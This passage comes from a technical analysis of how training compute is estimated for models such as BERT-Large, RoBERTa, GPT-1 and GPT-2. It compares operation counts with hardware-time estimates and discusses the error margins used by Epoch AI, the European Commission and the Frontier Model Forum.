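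*ELECTRA* assumes that the backward pass takes as many operations as the forward pass, and argues that this is exactly right for matrix multiplication. The backward pass actually takes twice as many. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.utils.flops_formulas* has a formula for BERT-type models that starts with a factor of 72, three times the 24 in the forward pass. Under *ELECTRA*'s assumption, that factor would be 48.

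Clark and colleagues also counted the embedding lookup as a full matrix multiplication, in which all but one of the inputs are zero, because some chips do this faster than an ordinary lookup. If BERT's software worked that way, the chips performed these operations, but operation counts normally leave them out. These operations add about a tenth to the forward pass for BERT-Large. They make up about a quarter of the total for BERT-Small, a 14-million-parameter version that Clark and colleagues trained themselves.

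The sequence length is missing from this list of assumptions. *FLOPs Computation* (2019), a web page that reproduces what appears to be the counting script for *ELECTRA*, has 512 tokens for every step of BERT-Large. With its settings, the layers take 604 million FLOP per token, the comparisons 50 million, the output layer 10 million and the embeddings 64 million:

2 × (604 + 50 + 10 + 64) × 10^6 × 131 × 10^9 ≈ 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP

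So this figure can be reproduced, but it contains errors in opposite directions. Correcting only the backward pass would raise it to 2.9 × 10^20. The comparisons and the output layer together make up only 8 percent of the *ELECTRA* total, so they can't explain the gap between that total and the literal count of 8.1 × 10^19. Clark and colleagues thank people for answering questions about six other models, but not about BERT, so they may have had only the BERT paper to work from.

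(The same tables have an entry of 7.1 × 10^20 for "BERT (ours)". This is a separate run in which Clark and colleagues trained the BERT-Large design for 464,000 steps with batches of 2,048. It is not an estimate for Google's original model.)

The higher total, 5.3 × 10^20 FLOP, is from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3. Its appendix uses the standard rule:

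6 × (355 × 10^6) × (250 × 10^9) ≈ 5.3 × 10^20 FLOP

The appendix leaves out the comparisons between tokens because they usually take less than 10 percent of the compute, as they do in BERT. Its parameter count for BERT-Large is slightly too high, at 355 million instead of the roughly 335 million found by a detailed count. The higher figure is the size of RoBERTa, a later model with a larger vocabulary that appears in the same table.

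The multiplication can be reproduced, but its most important input, the 250 billion tokens, can't. That is almost twice the number for 512-token sequences and about six times the number for the schedule as written, and the appendix doesn't explain it. Batches of 512 sequences instead of 256, of 512 tokens each, would give 262 billion, so someone may have used the wrong batch size, but this is a guess.

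### What the TPUs could have done

Devlin and colleagues don't say which generation of TPU they used. A TPU v2 chip has a peak speed of about 45 teraFLOP/s and a TPU v3 chip 123. In four days, 64 v2 chips could have performed:

64 × (4 × 86,400 s) × (45 × 10^12 FLOP/s) ≈ 1.0 × 10^21 FLOP

For v3 chips, the maximum is 2.7 × 10^21. At 33 percent utilization, the hardware-time estimates are 3.3 × 10^20 and 9.0 × 10^20 FLOP. (Using the 16 Cloud TPUs as the number of chips would make either one four times too low.)

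| Estimate for BERT-Large | Tokens (billions) | Training compute (FLOP) | Implied utilization, TPU v2 | Implied utilization, TPU v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* | 250 | 5.3 × 10^20 | 54% | 20% |
| Count, 512 tokens in every sequence | 131 | 2.6 × 10^20 | 26% | 10% |
| Count, two lengths, constant tokens per batch | 131 | 2.5 × 10^20 | 25% | 9% |
| Clark and colleagues | 131 | 1.9 × 10^20 | 19% | 7% |
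| Count, two lengths, 256 sequences per batch | 42.6 | 8.1 × 10^19 | 8% | 3% |

The hardware doesn't rule out any of these totals. Someone who expected about 30 percent utilization would prefer one of the counts that assume 131 billion tokens, or even the highest total if the chips were v3.

But low utilization is plausible for this run. Each step split 256 sequences across 64 chips, so each chip processed only four sequences, or 512 tokens during the first 90 percent of training. A v2 chip at peak speed could finish that arithmetic in about 0.02 seconds, but the average step took 0.35 seconds. After each step, the chips also had to combine their results and update about 335 million weights. Dettmers (2018), in a blog post about BERT's hardware, considers memory access the slowest part.

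A later run also suggests that about 10 percent was normal. Clark and colleagues trained their own copy of BERT-Base, the smaller version of the model, in four days on 16 TPU v3s. If they used 512 tokens throughout, as their script has it, a layer-by-layer count gives 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP and a utilization of 11 percent. (This takes "16 TPUv3s" to mean 16 chips.)

Google's original BERT-Base run also took four days on 16 chips. Its hardware utilization was 10 percent if the chips were v2 and every batch had 256 sequences, or 11 percent if the chips were v3 and the number of tokens per batch was constant. Knowing the TPU generation would therefore help to settle the batch size, and vice versa. Without either, BERT-Large's compute is uncertain by a factor of three.

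### RoBERTa: a simpler schedule and an ambiguous speed

In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) trained the BERT-Large design again with more data and much larger batches. They used full-length sequences of 512 tokens throughout, so counting tokens doesn't require accounting for changes in sequence length. The final model took 500,000 steps with batches of about 8,000 sequences, or 2.05 trillion tokens. A layer-by-layer count gives 4.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

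*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (the GPT-3 paper) gives a total of 4.3 × 10^21 FLOP, within 4 percent of the count. *ELECTRA* gives a lower figure, 3.2 × 10^21, because of the same assumption about the backward pass. Epoch AI lists 8.5 × 10^21, which is twice the GPT-3 paper's total, allowing for rounding. Doubling a second time for multiply-adds would produce that figure, though there could be another reason.

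For the hardware, Liu and colleagues report about one day on 1,024 V100s. This was for an earlier version with 100,000 steps, so applying it to the final model would make the estimate five times too low. The count for the one-day run is 8.2 × 10^20 FLOP. How well a hardware-time estimate agrees depends on which of the V100's peak speeds goes into it:

| Assumed arithmetic | Peak speed (teraFLOP/s) | Estimate at 30% utilization (FLOP) | Utilization implied by the count |
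|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 15 | 4.0 × 10^20 | 62% |
| FP16, ordinary cores | 28 | 7.4 × 10^20 | 33% |
| FP16, tensor cores | 125 | 3.3 × 10^21 | 7% |

The middle row agrees best, but probably by accident. Liu and colleagues used mixed precision, which does most of the multiplication in 16 bits and keeps some numbers in 32. The main reason to use it on V100s is to take advantage of their tensor cores. The run therefore probably reached only about 7 percent of the tensor cores' peak, and assuming the usual 30 percent would make the estimate about four times too high.

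The choice of totals also changes how much more compute RoBERTa appears to have used than BERT-Large. The GPT-3 paper's figures give a ratio of 8, and those in *ELECTRA* give 17. The layer-by-layer counts give about 50 if BERT's batches always had 256 sequences, and 17 if they had a constant number of tokens.

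## GPT-1 and GPT-2 (2018–2019): an unknown number of passes over the data

The paper on GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019, gives the sizes of the model and the dataset but not the number of epochs, the number of training steps or the hardware. Guesses at the number of epochs range from 20 to 100, and the compute estimate varies in proportion. The paper on its predecessor, GPT-1, does give the number of epochs, which allows a much firmer estimate.

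### GPT-1: a hundred epochs of an unmeasured corpus

Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, described GPT-1 in 2018. It is a Transformer that predicts the next token, with 12 layers, a width of 768 and a vocabulary of about 40,000 tokens. One matrix serves as both the embedding table and the output layer, so the number of weights is:

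12 × 12 × 768² + 40,000 × 768 ≈ 116 million

GPT-1 is usually said to have 117 million parameters, a count that includes some smaller parts of the model. At six FLOP per parameter, training takes 702 million FLOP per token. A layer-by-layer count gives 3 percent more.

OpenAI trained GPT-1 for 100 epochs on BooksCorpus, a collection of more than 7,000 unpublished books. "Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training" gives the batch size, 64 sequences of 512 tokens, but its description of the training omits the number of steps and the number of tokens in the corpus.

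OpenAI put the corpus at about 5 GB of text in its blog post on the model. A common rule of thumb for GPT-2's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, is four bytes per token. GPT-1's tokenizer was somewhat different, but the same rule gives roughly 1.25 billion tokens:

6 × (117 × 10^6) × (1.25 × 10^9) × 100 ≈ 8.8 × 10^19 FLOP

The BERT paper provides another basis for the estimate, since it reports 800 million words for the same corpus. Assuming a typical ratio of 1.25 tokens per word, that is a billion tokens, which gives 7.0 × 10^19 FLOP.

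OpenAI's blog post also has a compute estimate, which comes from chip time:

8 GPUs × 30 days × 12 teraFLOP/s × 0.33 = 0.96 petaflop/s-days

(The exact product is 0.95.) This equals 8.3 × 10^19 FLOP, between the two counts. The post calls the GPUs "P600", but NVIDIA's P600 is a workstation card with about a tenth of the 12 teraFLOP/s. That speed matches the P6000, so OpenAI probably dropped a zero from the name. Eight P6000s could have performed 2.5 × 10^20 FLOP in 30 days, so the two counts imply 28 or 35 percent utilization.

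*ELECTRA* lists a lower total for GPT-1, 4.0 × 10^19 FLOP. Its method, which undercounts the backward pass and adds the embedding lookup, gives about 620 million FLOP per token. The total then corresponds to 64 billion tokens, or 640 million per epoch if the calculation used 100 epochs. That would be fewer tokens than the corpus has words, so the total is probably too low.

Fine-tuning GPT-1 on particular tasks added very little to its training compute. The largest task dataset had about 550,000 examples, and the developers usually trained for three epochs. Even if every example had filled all 512 positions, three epochs would have been 0.8 billion tokens, less than 1 percent of the pre-training total.

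### GPT-2: compute for each possible number of tokens

The largest version of GPT-2 has 1.54 billion parameters. The estimate has one unknown, the number of tokens processed:

training compute ≈ 6 × (1.54 × 10^9) × tokens

The comparisons between tokens would add about 5 percent.

OpenAI's *Better Language Models and Their Implications*, which announced GPT-2, describes the training data as 40 GB of internet text. At four bytes per token, this dataset, called WebText, contains 10 billion tokens. Another estimate implies 8 billion. The table covers the main possibilities.

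| Assumption | Tokens processed (billions) | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 epoch of 10 billion tokens | 10 | 9.3 × 10^19 |
| 250,000 steps | 131 | 1.2 × 10^21 |
| 20 epochs of 8 billion tokens | 160 | 1.5 × 10^21 |
| 800,000 steps | 419 | 3.9 × 10^21 |
| 100 epochs of 8 billion tokens | 800 | 7.4 × 10^21 |
| 100 epochs of 10 billion tokens | 1,000 | 9.3 × 10^21 |

The rows with steps use batches of 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or 524,288 tokens per step.

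### Where the epoch counts come from

The guesses of 20 and 100 epochs appear in *One Epoch Is All You Need*, where Komatsuzaki (2019) argues that developers should collect more text instead of repeating it. The paper's table of earlier models lists GPT-2's epochs as "Not reported (20 or 100)", without a source. The same table lists 100 epochs for GPT-1, so Komatsuzaki may have based the higher guess on that model. Komatsuzaki also gives GPT-2 a ratio of 106 tokens per parameter for 20 epochs and 530 for 100. Multiplying either ratio by 1.5 billion parameters and dividing by the corresponding number of epochs gives the dataset of 8 billion tokens used in the table above.

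The figure of 800,000 steps comes from Weights & Biases' *Pretraining a 124-M Parameter GPT-2 Language Model*, one person's account of trying to reproduce the smallest version. It says, again without a source, that OpenAI trained its models for that many steps with batches of 512, which it equates with about 60 epochs. Thomas (2026), in *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?*, arrives at about 42 epochs from an online report and calls the numbers "shaky".

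These two estimates are probably the same one, with different numbers of epochs only because the datasets had different sizes. The 800,000 steps make 419 billion tokens, which is 42 epochs of the 10 billion tokens that Thomas assumes for WebText. The Weights & Biases author had prepared just under 7 million sequences of 1,024 tokens from a public imitation of WebText. That is about 7 billion tokens, so 419 billion tokens would be 60 epochs.

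When the number of epochs isn't reported, a documented schedule from a related project by the same developers is a better guide than general custom. In their 2020 study of scaling, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on an extended version of WebText. Their standard run had 250,000 steps with batches of 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens. On the same schedule, GPT-2 would have processed 131 billion tokens, or 13 to 16 epochs, but there is no evidence that it used this schedule.

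The number of epochs to assume for a language model depends on when it was trained. Komatsuzaki thought it was reasonable to assume 10 to 200 epochs for papers of that time that didn't report the number. Developers of later models often had enough text to train on most of it only once. Assuming one epoch for GPT-2 because that later became normal would give 9.3 × 10^19 FLOP, about the same as for GPT-1, which has one-thirteenth as many parameters.

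### What "32 TPUs" means

Reports about the hardware appeared soon after the announcement, but they differ in what they count. Synced (2019) relays a report in The Register that OpenAI used 256 Google Cloud TPU v3 cores at $256 per hour, for an unstated time. *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019) lists "32 TPUv3 chips" and 168 hours, which it attributes to GPT-2's developers on Reddit.

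A TPU v3 chip has two cores, and customers often called a whole four-chip device "a TPU". So 32 TPUs could mean 32 chips, with 64 cores in total, or 32 devices, with 128 chips and 256 cores in total. Only the second reading matches the reported 256 cores.

The price fits it too. At $256 per hour for 256 cores, each core costs $1 and each eight-core device $8. Strubell and colleagues use $8 per hour as their upper price, and get $43,008 for the week:

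32 × 168 hours × $8 = $43,008

If OpenAI had used 32 chips, it would have needed only eight devices, which would have cost $10,752. Strubell and colleagues therefore charged for 32 devices while calling them chips. They seem to have treated the two as the same throughout, because their entry for BERT-Base charges for 16 TPU v2s at $4.50 per hour each. That run used 16 chips, which is only four devices, so the listed upper cost of $6,912 should be $1,728.

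A Twitter post made the opposite mistake, taking the 256 to be the number of devices and putting the price at $2,048 per hour. A comment in *Ask HN*, a forum thread started by the user sharemywin, quotes the post and then a correction to 32 TPUs.

| Reading | Cores | Chips | Devices | Price per hour | Maximum FLOP in 168 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 chips | 64 | 32 | 8 | $64 | 2.4 × 10^21 |
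| 32 devices | 256 | 128 | 32 | $256 | 9.5 × 10^21 |
| 256 devices | 2,048 | 1,024 | 256 | $2,048 | 7.6 × 10^22 |

The last column uses the peak speed of 123 teraFLOP/s per chip. Google originally advertised 420 teraFLOP/s for the TPU v3, but a reader commenting on Tom's Hardware's *Google Now Offering Pods with 1,000 Cloud TPUs to the Public* points out that this seems to be the speed of a four-chip board, or 105 teraFLOP/s per chip. That would explain the 420 teraFLOP/s in Epoch AI's averages for 2019.

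Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, repeated the figures in 2026, writing that OpenAI trained GPT-2 on "32 TPU v3 chips for 168 hours" at $8 per hour per TPU (quoted in Willison, 2026). *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* (Karpathy, 2026) cites a 2019 Reddit thread and an online description of the model, so it isn't independent confirmation. Karpathy also multiplies 32 by $8, which again fits the price of a device rather than a chip.

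### A range for GPT-2

With 128 chips for a week and 30 percent utilization, the hardware-time estimate is:

128 × 604,800 s × (123 × 10^12 FLOP/s) × 0.30 ≈ 2.9 × 10^21 FLOP

This corresponds to about 310 billion tokens, or 31 epochs of 10 billion. The hardware also narrows down the guesses about training length:

| Assumption | Implied utilization, 128 chips | Implied utilization, 32 chips |
|---|---|---|
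| 250,000 steps | 13% | 51% |
| 20 epochs of 8 billion tokens | 16% | 62% |
| 800,000 steps | 41% | 163% |
| 100 epochs of 8 billion tokens | 78% | 311% |
| 100 epochs of 10 billion tokens | 97% | 389% |

If the reported time and hardware are even roughly right, GPT-2 did not train for 100 epochs. It could have trained for the 800,000 steps, but only at a high utilization of 41 percent. Patterson and colleagues report slightly less, 37 percent, for T5, a Google model from the same year on the same type of chip. That many steps would have been impossible on 32 chips.

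The lower end is harder to set. The copy of BERT-Base that Clark and colleagues trained on TPU v3s had a utilization of about 11 percent. The reproduction described by Weights & Biases took about 20 hours for 100,000 steps on 64 chips. If those steps used OpenAI's batch size, the run required 3.9 × 10^19 FLOP, or 7 percent of what the chips could have done in that time. Both models were less than a tenth the size of GPT-2's largest version, whose bigger matrices would have raised utilization, so 10 percent is a cautious minimum.

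Utilization between 10 and 41 percent gives about 1 × 10^21 to 4 × 10^21 FLOP, which corresponds to 100 to 420 billion tokens. An estimate of 2 × 10^21 FLOP would be within a factor of two of either end. That is precise enough for Epoch AI's "Confident" grade, which allows a factor of three, but the range depends on a training time known only from Reddit. If OpenAI really used 32 chips, the whole range would be four times lower.

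### Why reproductions don't reveal the original total

GPT-2's weights are public, so anyone can test a new model against the original. The compute or money needed to match it may differ from what OpenAI spent.

The compute used to match GPT-2's performance years later doesn't reveal how much GPT-2 itself used. In 2026, Karpathy trained a different model until it beat GPT-2's score on CORE, an average over 22 benchmarks. The run took 3.04 hours on eight H100s, a much newer NVIDIA chip, and cost about $73. At a BF16 peak of 989 teraFLOP/s per chip, the machine could have performed at most 8.7 × 10^19 FLOP in that time. That is less than GPT-2 would have needed for a single pass over WebText, and one-eleventh of the low end of the range above.

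Karpathy attributes the roughly 600-fold fall in cost to better hardware, software, algorithms and data. Some of these make each operation cheaper, and others reduce the number of operations. If the original ran on 128 chips, a dollar bought about five times as many peak-speed operations in 2026 as in 2019, and the new run had about 110 times fewer of them available. These estimates already assume a figure for the original hardware, so we can't use the cost of the new run to infer it.

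A reproduction with the original architecture has the same problem if its author chooses how long to train. *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) describes an earlier Karpathy project that trained the smallest version of GPT-2 on 10 billion tokens of newer web text, which works out to 7.4 × 10^18 FLOP. If OpenAI trained its own smallest version for 800,000 steps, it used 42 times as much compute.

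A student's reproduction of the full-size GPT-2 within months of its announcement is little help in estimating the original's total training compute. *Addendum*, a follow-up to the student's main post, reports that the reproduction took about a week on a 512-core TPU v3 machine that was "more powerful than the machine OpenAI used", which is true whether OpenAI had 64 cores or 256. The main post, *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, describes a run with a different optimization method and dataset, and the student hadn't seen OpenAI's training code.

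Training the same architecture on similar text until it predicts as well as the original would be more informative. The Weights & Biases run came fairly close to this. After almost 90,000 steps, its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was about 21.5, compared with 17.5 for OpenAI's model. This gap suggests that OpenAI trained for more than 90,000 steps, which is 47 billion tokens at OpenAI's batch size. But the author chose the learning rate without knowing OpenAI's, and a better choice might have narrowed the gap.

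The amount of training needed to match GPT-2 also depends on the test. Thomas trained models similar to the smallest GPT-2 on 3.2 billion tokens of newer web text, and several predicted held-out text from the same collection better than OpenAI's model did. After further training to follow instructions, however, they gave worse answers than OpenAI's model. Doubling the training to about 6.4 billion tokens improved the predictions again but made no clear difference to the answers, which still fell short.

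## How large the errors are and where they come from

OpenAI didn't publish the number of tokens GPT-2 processed, the hardware or the training time, so any total depends on assumptions or secondhand reports. For most of the other well-known models, compute can be estimated both by counting operations and from hardware and training time. The operation counts in this table correct errors in the published versions. The hardware-time estimates are published ones, except those for BERT-Large and RoBERTa, which assume 33 and 30 percent utilization.

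| Model | Operation count (FLOP) | Hardware-time estimate (FLOP) | Hardware ÷ count | Main cause of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 4.7 × 10^17 | 5.0 × 10^17 | 1.1 | Small choices in both |
| VGG, 16 layers | 8.8 × 10^18 | 1.0 × 10^19 | 1.1 | Training time known only as a range |
| Sequence-to-sequence, one network | 2.2 × 10^18 | 8.1 × 10^18 | 3.7 | Utilization about 10%, not 33% |
| Deep Speech 2 | 2.6 × 10^19 | 2.1 × 10^19 | 0.8 | Rough count |
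| Neural Architecture Search | 1.9 × 10^21 | 2.8 × 10^21 | 1.5 | Rough count or low utilization |
| GNMT, benchmark version | 9.9 × 10^18 | 1.4 × 10^20 | 14 | Near-peak speed assumed |
| Xception on JFT | 4.8 × 10^19 | 4.4 × 10^20 | 9.2 | Utilization about 4%, if the inferred batch size is right |
| Transformer, large | 9.6 × 10^18 | 2.3 × 10^19 | 2.4 | Near-peak speed assumed |
| GPT-1 | 7.0–8.8 × 10^19 | 8.3 × 10^19 | 0.9–1.2 | Number of tokens in the corpus |
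| BERT-Large | 0.8–2.5 × 10^20 | 3.3–9.0 × 10^20 | 1.3–11 | Batch size and TPU generation unknown |
| RoBERTa, 100,000 steps | 8.2 × 10^20 | 3.3 × 10^21 | 4.0 | Tensor cores mostly idle |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.4 × 10^23 | 7.7 × 10^23 | 0.9 | Utilization slightly above the assumed 40% |

The two estimates agree to within a factor of 1.7 for six of the twelve models. They differ by more for five, and in all five the hardware-time estimate is higher. The twelfth model, BERT-Large, could belong to either group.

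An estimate that assumes 33 percent utilization and is otherwise right can be at most three times too low, because no chip runs faster than its peak, but it can be too high by any factor, because actual utilization can be arbitrarily low. The Transformer paper raised its estimates further by using near-peak speeds. With 33 percent utilization, the ratio for the large Transformer would fall from 2.4 to 0.8 and the one for GNMT from 14 to 4.7.

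### Deep Speech 2 and Neural Architecture Search

Two of the pairs in the table come from OpenAI's 2018 analysis and show how much a close match can depend on a single rough input. For Deep Speech 2, Baidu's speech recognition system, the operation count assumes 20 epochs of 12,000 hours of speech, which the network reads in 50 time steps per second:

20 × 12,000 × 3,600 × 50 × (98 × 10^6) × 2 × 3 ≈ 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP

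OpenAI's estimate is 26,000 petaFLOP, or 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP, based on 98 million multiply-adds per time step. OpenAI counted seven recurrent layers with four weight matrices each and two fully connected layers, all 1,280 units wide, then doubled the result because the network had grown from 36 million to 72 million parameters. But before the doubling, these layers already have 1,280² × 30 ≈ 49 million weights, more than the original 36 million. Each weight in such layers is used in one multiply-add per time step, so a network with 72 million parameters should need about 72 million multiply-adds. That would lower the total to 1.9 × 10^19 FLOP, unless convolutional layers, which reuse their weights, make up the difference.

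The hardware-time estimate is:

16 × (5 × 86,400 s) × (6 × 10^12 FLOP/s) × 0.50 ≈ 2.1 × 10^19 FLOP

For Deep Speech 2, OpenAI assumed 50 percent utilization instead of its usual 33 percent. It made such exceptions when it had more specific information, and Dario Amodei, who co-wrote OpenAI's analysis, was also the first author of the Deep Speech 2 paper. Someone without that information would have assumed 33 percent and got 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP, so the two estimates would have differed by a factor of 1.9 instead of 1.2.

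For Neural Architecture Search, OpenAI's operation count for all 12,800 networks is 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP. The hardware-time estimate is:

800 × (28 × 86,400 s) × (4.2 × 10^12 FLOP/s) × 0.33 ≈ 2.7 × 10^21 FLOP

OpenAI printed 2.8 million petaFLOP, but its figure of 31 petaflop/s-days works out to about 2.7 million. The operation count assumes 10 billion multiply-adds per image for every network, even though the search tried different designs. Either an average of 14 billion or a utilization of 24 percent would make the two estimates agree, and the calculation gives no reason to prefer one explanation over the other.

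### Which way the errors push

Errors in compute totals come from differing conventions, missing facts, wrong assumptions, and estimates that cover different things. These examples are from the models above and a few others:

| Source | Example | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|
| Convention | Counting a multiply-add as one operation | × 0.5 |
| Convention | Treating the backward pass as equal to the forward pass | × 0.67 |
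| Convention | Including a repeated forward pass | × 1.33 |
| Missing fact | BERT-Large's batch size during short sequences | Uncertain by a factor of 3 |
| Missing fact | GPT-2's epochs (20 or 100) | Uncertain by a factor of 5 |
| Missing fact | MedBERT's number format | Uncertain by a factor of up to 8 |
| Wrong assumption | 33 percent utilization for Xception on JFT | × 9 |
| Wrong assumption | Every word uses every parameter (sequence-to-sequence) | × 5 |
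| Wrong assumption | Each weight is used once per image (AlexNet) | × 0.08 |
| Different object | Five translation networks instead of one | × 5 |
| Different object | RoBERTa's one-day run instead of the final one | × 0.2 |
| Different object | A whole architecture search instead of one design | × 12,800 |

Differences in counting conventions cause the least trouble. Their effects are small and known exactly, so anyone who notices a mismatch can correct it. But mismatches are hard to notice, because a total that is half the correct value rarely looks wrong.

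When a paper leaves out a fact, the estimator's assumption determines whether the compute estimate is too high or too low. For GPT-2, assuming one epoch would make the total far too low, while assuming 100 would make it too high.

For the models in the first table, wrong assumptions mostly raised the totals. OpenAI assumed 33 percent utilization, which was too high for several of them, and its formula for the translation system counted idle parameters as if they were in use. The main exception was applying a rule for language models to an image network, which lowered the total.

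The largest errors arise when two estimates cover different things, and comparing the two estimation methods can't reveal them. OpenAI's two estimates for Neural Architecture Search agree to within a factor of 1.5, but both are more than 10,000 times too high as estimates of the compute for one finished network. The only way to prevent these errors is to record which run, which dataset and how many networks each total covers.

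### How accurate the estimators say they are

OpenAI aimed for its compute estimates for models since 2012 to be within a factor of two to three of the true values. Epoch AI compared the two estimation methods on "a few models for which this is feasible" and found that the estimates differed by at most a factor of 1.7.

Later authors used this comparison, which covered only a few models, to support broader statements. Sevilla and colleagues cite it in their study of 123 systems to justify how they calculated confidence intervals, which was to multiply each compute estimate by a random number between ½ and 2. They drew the numbers from a log-uniform distribution, which makes doubling as likely as halving and puts half of the draws between 0.71 and 1.41. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, an external study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre,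 cite what appears to be the same comparison for the claim that the two methods "differ maximally within a factor of 2x", even when some information has to be guessed. Jaime Sevilla co-wrote both studies and the original comparison.

Epoch AI's database allows for much larger errors. Epoch AI gives each model one of three grades, which it defines as 90 percent confidence intervals:

| Grade | Margin | When it applies |
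|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times either way | The value is reported, or the estimator had to assume only the utilization |
| Likely | 10 times either way | There is further ambiguity, such as MedBERT's number format |
| Speculative | 31 times either way | The estimate rests mostly on plausible ranges, as for GPT-4 |

Each grade differs from the next by half an order of magnitude. A "Confident" total of 10^20 FLOP should therefore mean a 90 percent chance that the true value is between about 3 × 10^19 and 3 × 10^20.

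Epoch AI's confidence grade describes the most uncertain of three recorded values (training compute, number of parameters and dataset size), so it doesn't always refer to compute. The records have a confidence entry for 3,535 models but a compute figure for only 1,429, so at least 2,106 of those entries don't describe a compute figure.

The rule for the "Confident" grade also seems generous to hardware-time estimates. Four of the twelve in the first table are more than three times the operation count, but a 90 percent interval should miss only about one in ten. This comparison tests the database only indirectly, because some of the four involved more than a guess about utilization and Epoch AI prefers operation counts when it can make them. Still, it suggests that for models from before 2020, not knowing the utilization can be reason enough to use the wider "Likely" margin.

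### Can the factor of 1.7 be generalized?

The figure of 1.7 is probably about right for well-documented runs that used their chips normally, but there are several reasons not to treat it as a limit for other models.

The sample was small. Suppose Epoch AI compared estimates for eight models, and for all eight the estimates agreed to within a factor of 1.7. Even if the eight had been chosen at random, the estimates for up to 31 percent of all models could still disagree by more than that, at 95 percent confidence (0.69^8 ≈ 0.05).

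The models in the comparison weren't a random sample either. An estimator can compare the routes only if the paper describes the network, data, chips and training time. Developers who report all this may also have paid more attention to how efficiently their code ran. The comparison also leaves out models for which someone had to guess the batch size or chip type, where large errors are most likely. A newer comparison by Erben and colleagues shows similar agreement, but it too is limited to models in Epoch AI's database whose developers disclosed the necessary details.

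Two estimates can agree and both be wrong. For the translation system, the printed operation count was 3.3 times too high and the hardware-time estimate 3.7 times too high, so they agreed only because two unrelated mistakes happened to be about the same size. The five pairs that OpenAI published all differ by a factor of 1.5 or less, but this may be weaker support for Epoch AI's result than it looks. Agreement can also discourage people from checking further. An estimator who gets 7.3 and 8.1 has little reason to look for idle embedding tables, while one who gets 2.2 and 8.1 will probably go back to the paper.

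The spread of 1.7 measures how consistent the methods are under good conditions. The error in a particular total can be larger. Sevilla and colleagues' random factor never exceeds 2, so it doesn't allow for a case like Xception. Drawing the factors independently also assumes that errors in the estimates for different models are unrelated. If estimators assume 33 percent utilization for a group of models that ran at 10 percent, the totals for all of those models will be too high.

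### When to count and when to use chip time

For an outsider working from an old paper, counting operations is usually better because it avoids guessing the utilization. Other people can also find mistakes in a count. The errors in the published counts for the large Transformer and the translation system are visible in the formulas, and the papers contain the numbers needed to fix them. Nobody can recover the true utilization of a 2016 training run this way without a count.

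Counting operations doesn't work if the paper leaves out the architecture or the amount of data. It is also difficult when training involves more than forward and backward passes over a fixed dataset. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that taught itself to play Go, ran its network many times to evaluate positions before each move. A formula that counts only the passes used to update the weights would miss this computation, but an estimate based on chip time would include it. GNMT's reinforcement learning stage posed a similar problem.

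Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware-based method for regulation, partly for this reason. They add that it is simple and doesn't require a company to reveal its model's architecture or dataset size. A data center's owner could also confirm roughly how many chips a developer used and for how long. They acknowledge that chip time can't be used to tell which operations went to which training technique, and that it leaves out work done on other companies' machines, such as generating text that a developer buys from a closed model to use as training data.

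Their argument is stronger for a developer than for an outsider, because a developer can measure its own utilization. However, model FLOPs utilization, the measure that Erben and colleagues propose, is calculated from an operation count, so a hardware-based estimate that uses it still depends on the training method. If that count omits extra forward passes, multiplying chip time by the measured utilization omits them too.

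### Current rules and records

Epoch AI records a reported total if there is one, and otherwise prefers an operation count to a hardware-time estimate. Its database has separate fields for the method, the confidence grade and notes on the reasoning. The notes for Llama 2 70B, for example, contain both calculations, so a reader can redo them.

The method field also matters because Epoch AI has a third way to estimate compute, which it uses when a developer discloses almost nothing. It compares the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known, and infers the model's compute from the comparison. Using these estimates to study how compute affects benchmark scores would be circular, and Epoch AI advises researchers to filter them out.

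The European Commission's 2025 guidelines let companies use either route, or any other method, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30 percent and document the assumptions and uncertainties. This is much stricter than a factor of two or three, but companies have records that outsiders lack. The margin matters mainly near the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, above which the law presumes that a general-purpose model could pose systemic risk. A company could report 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that took 1.04 × 10^25 and still be within the permitted error.

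One of the Commission's own examples probably misses the 30 percent target. The developer of "Model H", a language model with a billion parameters, reported 370,000 hours on H100 chips. The Commission assumes 50 percent utilization and gets 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At six FLOP per parameter per token, using that much compute would take about 108 trillion tokens, three times as many as any other language model on the list. The others trained on 3.3 to 36 trillion. If Model H trained on 36 trillion tokens, its total would be 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP, a third of the Commission's figure, and utilization would be 16 percent. The chip-hours may also include work other than training this model.

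For the systemic-risk threshold, the guidelines also require a company to add up all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. This includes compute used to generate synthetic training data that isn't public, even data the company later discarded. It doesn't include evaluations, exploratory research or the training of a larger model whose outputs the new one is trained on. The total therefore covers more than the final training run, so comparing it directly with an older reconstructed figure would be a mistake.

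Recommendations differ on some of these choices. If a developer combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one mixture-of-experts model, the Commission's rule counts all ten, for a total of 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues suggest using the largest single figure, 10^25 FLOP, although they note that companies could exploit this.

The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, calls operation counting "more precise and often preferable" but accepts both methods. Like the Commission, it counts every operation equally regardless of number format and leaves out recomputation and discarded experiments. It accepts simplifications that together change the total by less than 5 percent. The six-FLOP rule doesn't always meet that standard. For Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's 2024 language model, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the rule and 4.06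 × 10^25 from a detailed count, a difference of about 6 percent.

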